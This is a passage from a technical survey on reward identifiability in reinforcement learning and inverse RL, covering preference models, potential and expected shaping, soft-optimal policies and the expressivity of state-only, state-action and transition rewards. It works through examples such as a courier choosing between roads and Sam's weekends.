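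*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) measures regret with respect to the policy that produced the fragment, so that a poor policy gets no credit for a lucky outcome. The score, Q^π(s,a) − V⋆(s), also depends on the reward only through value functions. Removing luck from the score also removes the information needed to detect a redistribution.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong preference model can fit the data and still infer the wrong rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people compare by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return. In the courier's case, the algorithm would infer that the two short-road outcomes are equally good and that each is better than the long road by 1. The scheme (4, 4), with 3 for the long road, fits the person's answers perfectly, even if that person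 thinks a puncture lowers the reward by 20.

Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return adds a value V for the fragment's last state to the partial return. V represents what the person expects to happen afterwards, which may be wrong. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, two artificial judges had the same goal, but one believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both. The cumulative advantage model would require the judges' beliefs to be correct.

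Whether this score exposes a redistribution depends on the form of the reward. With a transition reward, comparing (s,a,s') with the empty fragment at s' cancels V(s') and leaves R(s,a,s'), which exposes the redistribution. But Marklund and Van Roy use a state-action reward, so any difference between outcomes has to go into V. If a person scores the courier's journeys at 10, −20 and 3, the model fits them by making "delivered" worth 30 more than "punctured" and the short road worth 7 more than the long one, although the short road's true expected reward is only 1 higher. If the puncture scored −30 instead, the short road would average only 2 and the long road would be better, but the fitted reward would still be 7 higher for the short road.

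Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than partial return in a delivery game on a grid. But the game was deterministic, and in a deterministic game regret and the change in expected return rank fragments from the same starting state identically. The result therefore cannot show whether people would rate a courier lower for having a puncture after making a sensible decision.

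Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a version with chance by adding tunnels that carried the vehicle to a random other tunnel. Entering a tunnel was a good gamble far from the goal but a bad one close to it. Ten people in each group compared paths, and only the wording of the question differed. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" moved answers slightly towards regret, and asking which path people would "prefer to start with" moved them slightly towards the change in expected return. Neither effect was statistically significant, but the second question also moved answers significantly towards regret, which it was not meant to do. With groups this small, the experiment doesn't settle how people treat luck.

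The same researchers suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. Judgements of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the courier, judgements of outcomes would reveal how bad a puncture is, and judgements of decisions would confirm that the short road is still the right choice.

The distinction largely disappears in the usual training of language models on human preferences. Cho and colleagues point out that many studies assume a deterministic process, in which the prompt and the response fix the next state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard setup as having no state transitions, with the whole response as one action. Either way, there is no second outcome to which a redistribution could move reward. A second outcome becomes possible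 once the next state includes something the model does not control, such as a user's reply.

### Objectives that depend on risk

A risk-sensitive agent's behaviour alone can reveal a redistribution. Suppose the courier maximises the mean reward minus 0.01 times the variance. The short road is then worth 4 − 1.44 = 2.56 under (10, −20), 4 under (4, 4) and 4 − 0.64 = 3.36 under (0, 20). The long road has no variance and is worth 3, so the courier takes it only under the original scheme.

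Even this courier's behaviour does not fully determine the rewards. If a delivery pays x and the average stays at 4, the variance is 4(x − 4)², which is 144 for both x = 10 and x = −2. The scheme (−2, 28) therefore leads to the same choice as (10, −20). A courier who minimised the probability of a loss would distinguish the two schemes, since that probability is 0.2 under (10, −20) and 0.8 under (−2, 28).

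The observer has to know the agent's attitude to risk. An observer who assumed that the courier cared only about the mean would conclude from the choice of the long road that the short road averages no more than 3. Skalse and Abate note that most work on IRL makes this assumption, although people are often sensitive to risk.

Risk also matters when a designer replaces a transition reward with its average, as planning methods routinely do. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) describes a shop that can stock at most two items. Ordering two items for an empty shop costs 8, and each sale brings in 8. Demand is zero, one or two items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the reward is −8, 0 or 8. The average reward is 0, and a reward function that contains only this average doesn't show that the shop can lose money.

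Ma and Yu estimated the distribution of the shop's long-run return for a fixed ordering policy with γ = 0.95 and compared the estimates with simulations. The largest gap between the estimated and simulated cumulative probabilities was 0.145 with the averaged reward and 0.012 with a method that kept the individual rewards. Averaging the reward led to errors of up to about 0.15 for Value-at-Risk, which concerns the probability that the return falls short of a threshold.

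The averaged reward also made the return look less variable than it was. Ma and Yu explain that averaging removes the variation between outcomes of the same action. This always holds for the reward of a single step, but averaging can make the return over several steps more variable. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an action is equally likely to give rewards of −5 now and 5 later, or 5 now and −5 later. The return is 0 either way. Replacing the immediate reward with its average of 0 makes the return 5 or −5, so its variance rises from 0 to 25.

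Ma and Yu add states instead of averaging. Each transition, together with its reward, becomes a state of a new MDP, and the agent collects the reward on leaving that state. The courier would arrive in "short road, delivered" or "short road, puncture" and then receive 10 or −20. The reward comes one step late, so they divide it by γ to compensate. They prove that every policy in the old MDP has a counterpart in the new one with the same distribution of returns. The new MDP can be much larger. A grid of 100 squares with four moves can grow to as many as 40,100 states. Their earlier paper, *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016), used transitions as states for tasks of fixed length.

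## Potential shaping when the reward cannot see the next state

A policy determines the reward less precisely than a Q-function does, because a softmax policy depends only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Shifting all the Q-values in a state by the same amount therefore doesn't change the policy. Potential shaping is the change to the reward that produces such shifts.

### Shaping a transition reward

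Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a transition reward. The number Φ(s) is called the potential of the state s, and it is zero at terminal states. Over a fragment that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added terms sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as the run continues, so shaping changes the return of a complete run by −Φ(s₀).

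Both Q^π(s,a) and V^π(s) therefore fall by Φ(s) for every policy, so the advantages and the optimal policies stay the same. Skalse and colleagues show that the soft Q-function also falls by Φ(s). The entropy bonus depends only on the policy, so shaping lowers every policy's total of reward and bonus from s by the same Φ(s), and the soft-optimal policy stays the same too.

### Averaging over the next state

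A state-action reward generally cannot contain the term γΦ(s'), because one action can lead to several states with different potentials. It can contain the average of that term:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s).

This is expected shaping. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) derives it the same way, by averaging the transition form over next states. The formula contains the dynamics, so the same potential can change the reward differently in an environment with different dynamics.

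In the example of Sam's weekends, let the healthy state have a potential of 10 and the sick state a potential of 0, with γ = 0.8 as before. Partying while healthy keeps Sam healthy with probability 0.7, so expected shaping adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 10 = −4.4 to the reward for partying.

| State and action | Original reward | Expected shaping | New reward | Old optimal Q-value | New optimal Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
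| Healthy, party | 10 | −4.4 | 5.6 | 35.71 | 25.71 |
| Healthy, relax | 7 | −2.4 | 4.6 | 35.10 | 25.10 |
| Sick, party | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 22.00 | 22.00 |
| Sick, relax | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 23.81 | 23.81 |

Sam's best choices are the same under both rewards, but for different reasons. Under the original reward, Sam gives up 2 points of immediate pleasure for later health by relaxing while sick. Under the new reward, relaxing while sick also gives Sam more immediate pleasure.

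A constant potential k adds γk − k = −(1 − γ)k to every reward. So if there are no terminal states, adding the same number to every reward is a special case of expected shaping. The condition is needed because the potential has to be zero at terminal states.

No two potentials produce the same change. If two did, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = γE[D(s') | s,a] for every state-action pair. D would then be zero, by the argument used earlier for the gap between two Q-functions. Without terminal states, the changes therefore form a linear space with one dimension per state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write this space as the column span of the matrix E − γP, where E and P each have a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. Each row of E has a 1 in the current state's column and zeros elsewhere, and the same row of P contains the probabilities of the next states.

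### What a soft-optimal policy leaves open

Expected shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that, for state-action rewards, nothing else does. Fix the dynamics, the discount factor and λ, and let π be a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Their theorem is that for every function v of states there is exactly one state-action reward that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value function, namely

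r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s') | s,a].

To see that no other reward will do, take the logarithm of the softmax formula. It gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q^λ(s,a) − V^λ(s) = r(s,a) + γE[V^λ(s') | s,a] − V^λ(s).

Setting V^λ = v and solving for r gives the reward in the theorem.

It remains to show that this reward really does have the value function v. By construction, r(s,a) + γE[v(s') | s,a] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for the soft value function gives

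λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

where the sums run over actions and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the equation that defines V^λ.

That equation has only one solution. The function λ log Σ exp(x(a)/λ) never changes by more than the largest change in any x(a), which Kang proves for λ = 1. So the largest gap between two solutions is at most γ times itself, and is again zero. Hence V^λ = v, and the softmax formula returns π. Cao and colleagues instead prove this step by applying Jensen's inequality at the states where V^λ − v is smallest and largest.

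The function v is arbitrary, so the policy fixes the reward up to one free number per state. Suppose the same policy is soft-optimal for r₁ and r₂, with value functions v₁ and v₂. Subtracting the two formulas gives

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s') | s,a] − Φ(s), with Φ = v₁ − v₂,

which is expected shaping.

With λ = 1, a soft-optimal Sam parties with probability 0.63 when healthy and 0.13 when sick. The true value function is 37.54 when Sam is healthy and 25.26 when sick, and with v set to these values, the formula returns the true rewards of 10, 7, 2 and 0. If v is set to zero instead, the formula reduces to log π(a|s).

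| State and action | Probability | Reward if v is the true value function | Reward if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, party | 0.63 | 10 | −0.46 |
| Healthy, relax | 0.37 | 7 | −1.00 |
| Sick, party | 0.13 | 2 | −2.07 |
| Sick, relax | 0.87 | 0 | −0.14 |

Both rewards produce the same behaviour. Under the second, Sam can ignore the future because both states have the same value. The observer therefore cannot tell whether a sick Sam rests for the sake of later health or simply dislikes parties while ill. Cao and colleagues argue that the basic difficulty of IRL is that the data mix immediate rewards with preferences about future states. They add that many maximum-entropy IRL methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, and so assume that the observed agent is short-sighted.

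The theorem also implies that two transition rewards have the same soft-optimal policy exactly when their expected rewards differ by expected shaping. Applying potential shaping with the same Φ to the first reward makes the expected rewards equal, so any remaining difference is a redistribution. The policy therefore determines a transition reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues prove directly. They show that the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to the same changes.

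### Earlier and later versions of the result

Economists reached a similar result nearly two decades earlier. Cao and colleagues credit it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in whose model agents randomise their choices differently. Kang calls Magnac and Thesmar's theorem the classical identification result for dynamic discrete choice.

Kang also associates Magnac and Thesmar with the anchor-action assumption, which removes the ambiguity by treating the reward of one action in each state as known. If a₀ is the anchor action, the formula in the theorem becomes an equation for v:

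v(s) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s') | s,a₀].

For γ below 1 this has exactly one solution, and v gives the rewards of all the other actions. For instance, the courier's behaviour at λ = 1 shows that the short road is worth 1 more than the long road. If the observer knows that the long road is worth 3, the short road must be worth 4. The assumption supplies the one number per state that the policy does not determine, but the result is only as accurate as those numbers. An observer who wrongly believed that the long road was worth 0 would conclude that the short road was worth 1.

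When the process stops after a fixed number of steps and the reward may vary from step to step, Cao and colleagues find the same ambiguity at each step. The observer can choose a value for every state at every time except the last, where the final reward fixes it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results for such processes from finite sets to general (Borel) state and action spaces, which can include continuous quantities such as a robot's position or a motor's force. In the softmax formula, a probability density over actions replaces π(a|s), and the logarithm of that density still equals the difference between the soft Q-value and the state's value, divided by the weight of the entropy bonus. The freely chosen values at each step then become a freely chosen function of the state.

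### Why the entropy bonus matters

The theorem needs every action to have a positive probability, and the entropy bonus guarantees this. A strictly optimal policy leaves far more open. For an observer who knows all the optimal actions in each state, the condition that Skalse and colleagues derive becomes, for state-action rewards,

r(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s') | s,a] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal. The function Ψ is free, like v in the soft-optimal case, but now the reward of every suboptimal action can also fall by any amount. Partying while sick has an advantage of −1.81 for Sam, and any other negative number would fit Sam's optimal policy equally well.

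An incentive to randomise is not enough for the result to hold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with a single state and two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.88, and an observer can recover the gap of 2 from the log-odds. They then replace the bonus with a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared probabilities. This penalty also favours mixing the two actions, but the agent now chooses the better action every time. It would do so for any gap of 1 or more, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1.

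A binding constraint has a similar effect even when the agent receives the entropy bonus. Suppose a safety rule caps the probability of the better action at 0.75. The agent then chooses that action with probability 0.75 whenever the gap is at least log 3, or about 1.10. If the true gap is 2, an observer who knows about the rule can infer only that the gap is at least log 3, while one who doesn't will infer that it is 1.10. In their general theorem, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour contains all expected shaping, plus extra directions for each constraint that holds with equality.

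### How many numbers behaviour reveals

Let n be the number of states and k the number of actions. Cao and colleagues count nk numbers in a state-action reward but only n(k − 1) independent numbers in a policy, because the k probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves n of the reward's numbers free, one for each state.

A transition reward has n²k numbers. Redistribution hides nk(n − 1) of them, and shaping hides another n, since the two kinds of change have only the zero function in common. The remainder is

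n²k − nk(n − 1) − n = n(k − 1),

exactly as many as for a state-action reward. The wider form adds nk(n − 1) unknowns and behaviour determines none of them. "Hides" here refers to dimensions: the data fix certain combinations of the rewards, not individual entries in the reward function.

| Environment | Form of reward | Numbers in the reward | Hidden by redistribution | Hidden by shaping | Revealed by behaviour |
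|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam: 2 states, 2 actions | Transition | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Sam: 2 states, 2 actions | State-action | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 states, 2 actions | Transition | 18 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 states, 2 actions | State-action | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Grid: 100 states, 4 actions | Transition | 40,000 | 39,600 | 100 | 300 |
| Grid: 100 states, 4 actions | State-action | 400 | 0 | 100 | 300 |

The policy reveals the gaps between the soft Q-values in each state, which equal λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) for two actions a and b. For Sam, the gap is 0.54 in favour of partying when healthy and 1.93 in favour of relaxing when sick. For state-action rewards with k actions, the hidden fraction is 1/k, or a half with two actions and a quarter with four. For transition rewards with n states, the revealed fraction is (k − 1)/(nk), which shrinks as n grows.

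These counts assume no terminal states. In the courier example, the convention for terminal states sets their rewards and potentials to zero, leaving only the expected rewards of the two roads and the potential of the depot. Changing the depot's potential shifts both expected rewards by the same amount, so only the gap of 1 between them can be recovered from behaviour.

### Restricting the domain after combining the changes

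In an appendix on narrower forms of reward, Skalse and colleagues consider how their results change if the reward cannot depend on the next state. This restriction rules out redistribution. They add that in most environments it also rules out some potential shaping, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) usually varies with s'. They conclude that Boltzmann policies then have the same invariances as noisy comparisons between trajectories, so demonstrations and comparisons would leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

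A small environment shows that this conclusion fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. Every run starts in state 1. From state 1, action a leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and action b always leads to state 1. In state 2, both actions keep the agent there, where it can still earn rewards. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 1.

Expected shaping adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.45 to the reward of (1,a) and nothing to the reward of (1,b). It adds 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 to both actions in state 2, which lowers the value of that state by 1. Action a leads to state 2 with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the lower value of state 2 reduces the value of taking a by 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. The extra reward for a exactly offsets this reduction, so the agent's policy stays the same.

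Individual runs do not balance in this way. An agent that reaches state 2 after one step loses 0.1 on every later step, which lowers its discounted return, measured from the start of the run, by 0.9.

| Run from state 1 | Change in return from potential shaping | Change in return from expected shaping |
|---|---|---|
| b forever | 0 | 0 |
| a, back to state 1, then b forever | 0 | 0.45 |
| a, on to state 2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45 |

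If all the original rewards are zero, a person with Boltzmann noise is equally likely to prefer either of any two trajectories. After expected shaping, a person with β = 1 prefers the second trajectory in the table to the third with probability 0.71. Comparisons between trajectories therefore reveal a change that no soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy can reveal.

The mistake is to restrict the two kinds of change separately. Potential shaping alone turns the zero reward into 0 for (1,a,1) and 0.9 for (1,a,2), which is not a state-action reward. Redistribution alone cannot turn one state-action reward into another. But shaping followed by redistribution replaces 0 and 0.9 with their average of 0.45, which gives a state-action reward again. We therefore have to combine the two changes before discarding the results that depend on the next state.

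Skalse and Abate refine the earlier remark in this way. They warn that restricting a combination of changes differs from combining the restricted changes, with shaping and redistribution as their example. If each is restricted separately, redistribution allows only the identity, and shaping allows only constant potentials. If they are combined first and then restricted, they allow expected shaping with an arbitrary potential, which agrees with the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

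The earlier appendix allows every potential in a deterministic environment, on the grounds that the state and action determine the next state. This combines potential shaping with redistribution, because the shaped reward can ignore s' completely only if its values on impossible transitions also change, and changing those values is a redistribution.

Whether policies and noisy comparisons of complete runs leave the same ambiguity in the reward depends on the dynamics. Suppose that all runs start in one state and that the agent can reach every other state from there. Expected shaping can then go undetected in the comparisons only if Φ takes the same value at all the possible next states of each state-action pair. In that case, expected shaping and potential shaping coincide on every possible transition. In the two-state environment, action a can lead to either state, so Φ has to be constant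 to meet this condition. Comparisons therefore determine three of the four dimensions of the state-action reward, while the policy determines two. In a deterministic environment, each pair has only one possible next state, so every potential meets the condition, and policies and comparisons leave the same ambiguity.

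## What state-only rewards can and cannot express

With fixed dynamics, a state-action reward can produce the same behaviour as any transition reward in an agent that maximises its expected return. A state-only reward cannot always do so, because it ignores the action as well as the next state. Its Q-function is

Q^π(s,a) = r(s) + γE[V^π(s') | s,a],

so the action matters only through the probabilities of the next states. Two actions with the same next-state probabilities have the same Q-value under every state-only reward and every policy. An optimal agent is indifferent between them, and a soft-optimal agent takes them equally often.

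### Acts that leave no trace

Suppose a company forbids its couriers to open parcels. If opening a parcel doesn't affect the journey, and the state doesn't include the condition of the seal, no state-only reward can discourage it. A state-only reward also can't favour an easy way of lifting a box over a tiring one if both put the box in the same place and the state doesn't include fatigue.

Recording in the state whether the seal is broken makes it possible to penalize opening the parcel, but the agent receives the penalty on every step while the seal is broken. In a process that never ends, with γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1.11 per step gives a total discounted penalty of about 10 for one opening. Opening the parcel a second time adds no further penalty, because the seal is already broken.

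When two actions lead to nearly the same distribution over next states, a state-only reward can give them substantially different values only if it varies widely across states. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states, and let w be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. The values of two states can differ by at most w/(1 − γ), so the Q-values of the two actions can differ by at most γδw/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, a difference of 1 between the actions requires state-only rewards that span at least 111 points, while state-action rewards need to span only 1 point.

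*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, has an example where this matters. An agent on a small grid tries to reach an exit worth +1 and avoid one worth −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the penalty per step is less than about 0.02, the best action in the square beside the bad exit is to walk into an obstacle on the opposite side. The agent hits the obstacle four times on average before it slips out of the square. The state-only reward gives these collisions the same penalty as any other step, so a designer worried about damage to a robot would have to add something to the state.

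### Recording the missing facts in the state

The same chapter remarks in a footnote that rewards of the form R(s,a,s') do not fundamentally change the problem. It leaves the justification to the conversion exercise mentioned earlier.

One solution inserts an intermediate state for every triple (s,a,s'). Taking action a in state s leads to this intermediate state with the original probability P(s'|s,a). The agent collects the reward there, and its only available action leads to s'. Each original step now takes two, so the discount factor per step becomes √γ. The reward arrives one new step late, so the designer divides it by √γ. Every run then has the same return as before.

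A shorter version keeps the old discount factor and stores in the next state how the agent arrived, as in Ma and Yu's method. For the courier, two states replace "delivered". The designer again divides each payment by γ to offset the one-step delay. With γ = 0.9, the payments are as follows.

| State after the journey | Original reward | Payment in the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered by short road | 10 | 11.11 |
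| Delivered by long road | 3 | 3.33 |
| Punctured | −20 | −22.22 |

The depot pays nothing, and the courier moves to a terminal state after collecting the payment. The short road is still worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 11.11 − 0.2 × 22.22) = 4, and the long road is still worth 0.9 × 3.33 = 3. The returns of individual journeys are also unchanged at 10, 3 and −20. The conversion does not work for γ = 0, because an agent that ignores the future is indifferent between all actions under a state-only reward, however detailed the states are.

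The new states need to record only what the reward depends on. For the robot that loses a point each time it hits the outer wall, they need to record only whether its last step ended in a collision. Of the 100 squares on its grid, 36 touch the wall, so 36 extra states are enough, each with a reward of −1/γ.

A reward g(s') for arriving in a state needs no extra states at all if the process never ends. Paying g(s)/γ in each state instead is potential shaping with Φ(s) = −g(s)/γ, because

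g(s') − γg(s')/γ + g(s)/γ = g(s)/γ.

### When the observer has no such record

A designer can add states at will, but Skalse and colleagues object that an observer may have no data about the added states. In that case, using a state-only reward means making an assumption about the agent.

Suppose an observer keeps the courier's original states and assumes that "delivered" gives a reward of d and "punctured" a reward of p, once each, before the process stops. With γ = 0.9, the short road is worth 0.9(0.8d + 0.2p) and the long road 0.9d, so the short road is better by 0.18(p − d). A soft-optimal courier with λ = 1 behaves as if the short road were better by 1. Under the observer's assumption, the short road's only possible advantage is that it sometimes leads to a puncture, so the observer will infer that a puncture is worth 5.56 more than a delivery. It is really worth 30 less than a delivery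 by the same road.

Data on the extra states would remove this error, but the true payments would still be unknown. The courier makes no choice after the journey, so the choice of road is still the only evidence. Lowering the payment in "delivered by short road" by 1 and raising the payment in "punctured" by 4 leaves the short road's value unchanged. This ambiguity remains after the conversion, but what was a redistribution over successor states in the original environment is expected shaping in the enlarged one, with a potential of 1 in "delivered by short road", −4 in "punctured" and 0 elsewhere.

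### A test for observed behaviour

Some policies are incompatible with every state-only reward, and Cao and colleagues give an exact test for this. By their earlier theorem, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π are λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s') | s,a], one for each function v. A state-only reward fits if some choice of v makes this expression the same for every action. Setting the expression for action a equal to the one for a fixed reference action a₀ gives

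λ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)) v(s')

for every state and action. The policy passes the test exactly when these equations have a solution v.

Cao and colleagues observe that there are many more equations than unknowns. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) equations, one for each state and non-reference action, and n unknown values of v. Adding a constant to v does not change the right-hand side, so the right-hand side depends on at most n − 1 independent quantities. The policies that satisfy the equations therefore form a set of at most n − 1 dimensions, while the set of all policies has n(k − 1). Even with two actions, almost every policy violates the equations if both actions are available in every state.

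Sam's soft-optimal policy is an example. Let d be the value of being healthy minus the value of being sick. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.8, Sam's log-odds of partying over relaxing are 0.54 when healthy and −1.93 when sick, so the two equations are

0.54 = 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.95)d = −0.2d,

−1.93 = 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.50)d = −0.32d.

The first gives d = −2.7 and the second d = 6.0, so no state-only reward explains both. Partying while healthy suggests that Sam wants to fall sick, but relaxing while sick suggests that Sam wants to recover. If Sam cared only about health, with 7 points for a healthy weekend and 0 for a sick one, Sam would relax with probability 0.90 when healthy and 0.97 when sick.

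When the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For Sam it gives d = 3.6. Under the resulting reward, partying is better than relaxing by 1.26 when Sam is healthy and worse by 0.79 when Sam is sick. Partying actually gives Sam 3 points more than relaxing when healthy and 2 more when sick, so this method gets the sign wrong when Sam is sick.

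Passing the test is weak evidence for a state-only reward if there are few equations. The courier makes only one choice, so there is only one equation, and even the observer who thought the courier wanted punctures had solved it. The test can also fail when the true reward is state-only, because policies estimated from a finite sample almost never satisfy the equations exactly. An observer therefore has to judge whether sampling error could explain the mismatch.

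### Tasks for a designer

Sam's strictly optimal policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, and state-only rewards also cannot make this policy strictly optimal. In both states, relaxing gives Sam a higher chance of being healthy next than partying does. If health is more valuable than sickness, Sam should therefore always relax, and if sickness is more valuable, Sam should always party. If the two are equally valuable, every policy is optimal.

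State-action rewards do not have this problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a reward of 0 for the actions a policy may take and −1 for all others is enough to make that policy optimal. This works for any choice of permitted actions, provided that every state has at least one.

Some tasks cannot be expressed with any of the three forms of reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies what a designer can convey through a reward that depends only on the current step. The reward can take s, (s,a) or (s,a,s') as input, and the main theorem covers all three together without ranking them. One example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one of the states. Two policies accomplish this. Any reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so using the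 same action in both states becomes optimal too. For the same reason, no reward can express the task of picking any direction on a grid and always moving that way.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards defined on the same state space as the task. If the state also records the agent's first direction, a reward of 0 for repeating it and −1 for changing it expresses the second task. Adding information to the state also works for the courier, but the second task requires it even with a transition reward.

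The appendix by Abel and colleagues contains a result specific to state-only rewards. A starting state leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the task is to take action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. In one environment, a keeps the agent where it is and b moves it to the other state. In a second environment, a and b swap effects.

| Environment | Effect of a in state 1 | Effect of b in state 2 | State that must pay more |
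|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stay in state 1 | Move to state 1 | State 1 |
| Second | Move to state 2 | Stay in state 2 | State 2 |

A state-only reward can express the task in either environment alone, but no single state-only reward works in both. A reward of −1 for each wrong action in states 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, does work in both, so this example does not extend to state-action or transition rewards. Abel and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that similar cases exist for those rewards too.

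### What optimal actions reveal about the dynamics

The form of the reward also affects what an observer who knows the reward can learn about the dynamics. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, supposes that the observer knows the optimal actions in every state for every reward of a given form. Two sets of dynamics are equivalent for that form if they always have the same optimal actions. Equivalence for transition rewards implies equivalence for state-action rewards, which implies equivalence for state-only rewards, because each narrower form is a special case of the wider one. Batra proves that neither implication holds in reverse.

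Sam's weekends can illustrate the gap between transition and state-action rewards. The table compares the original dynamics with an altered version.

| State and action | Chance of being healthy next, original | Chance of being healthy next, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, party | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Healthy, relax | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Sick, party | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Sick, relax | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With γ = 0.8, the original and altered environments have the same advantages under every state-action reward. The alteration makes the effect of relaxing on Sam's health 0.8 times as large in both states, but it also makes the difference in value between health and sickness 1.25 times as large, so the two changes cancel. Under the original reward, for example, that difference rises from 11.90 to 14.88, while the advantage of partying when sick remains −1.81.

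Batra's theorem describes all such pairs. Dynamics P₁ and P₂ are equivalent for state-action rewards exactly when

P₂(·|s,a) = (P₁(·|s,a) + (1/γ)e_sᵀ(L − I))L⁻¹

for some invertible matrix L whose rows each sum to 1. Here I is the identity matrix, and e_sᵀ is a row vector with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by L converts each policy's value function under P₁ into its value function under P₂. The advantages are identical for every policy and reward, so the optimal actions reveal exact differences between Q-values as well as their order. For Sam, L has the rows (1.05, −0.05) and (−0.2, 1.2).

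A transition reward can distinguish the two versions because it can depend on the next state. Suppose that partying while healthy gives a reward of 3 if Sam stays healthy and −7 if Sam falls sick, and everything else gives 0. Under the original dynamics, the expected reward for partying while healthy is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so every action is optimal. Under the altered dynamics it is 0.77 × 3 − 0.23 × 7 = 0.7, so Sam should party when healthy. Batra uses the same idea to prove that transition rewards can identify the next-state probabilities of every action in any state with more than one action. The probabilities in a state with only one action can remain unidentified, but only if a reward for visiting that state would never affect any decision.

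State-only rewards reveal less than state-action rewards. Batra shows this with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. Each entry below is the probability that the next state is 1.

| Current state | First dynamics, a | First dynamics, b | Second dynamics, a | Second dynamics, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Action b always makes state 1 more likely than a does, so it is the better action exactly when state 1 has the higher value. Let D be the optimal value of state 1 minus that of state 0. If b is optimal in both states, then

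D = r(1) − r(0) + γ(P(1|1,b) − P(1|0,b))D.

To solve for D, we divide r(1) − r(0) by 1 + 0.1γ under the first dynamics and by 1 under the second. If a is optimal in both states, the divisors are 1 − 0.1γ and 1 + 0.2γ. All four divisors are positive, so D has the same sign as r(1) − r(0). Under both dynamics, the agent should therefore choose b if state 1 has the higher reward, a if state 0 does, and either if the rewards are equal.

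A state-action reward can make different actions optimal under the two dynamics. Let γ = 0.9, and let the reward be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with a penalty of 0.2 for taking b in state 0. Under the first dynamics, b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, which is worth about 0.40. This exceeds the penalty, so the agent should take b. Under the second, b raises that chance by only 0.1, which is worth about 0.10, so the agent should take a. Every state-action reward is also a transition reward, so state-only rewards are the only one of the three forms that cannot separate these dynamics in this way.

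In Sam's case, the dynamics consist of four probabilities. An observer who knows the optimal actions for infinitely many transition rewards can determine all four. With infinitely many state-action rewards, the observer can only narrow them to a two-dimensional family. With infinitely many state-only rewards, the observer learns only that relaxing is the healthier choice in both states, and all four probabilities can vary as long as that remains true. Batra leaves open how much a finite collection of rewards would reveal.

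## When behaviour identifies a state-only reward

If the true reward is state-only and the observer knows this, behaviour can reveal nearly all of it. Sam's soft-optimal policy left two of the four numbers in a state-action reward undetermined. A state-only reward for Sam has two numbers, and the policy determines the difference between them. How much the policy reveals depends on the dynamics, and in some other environments very different state-only rewards lead to the same policy.

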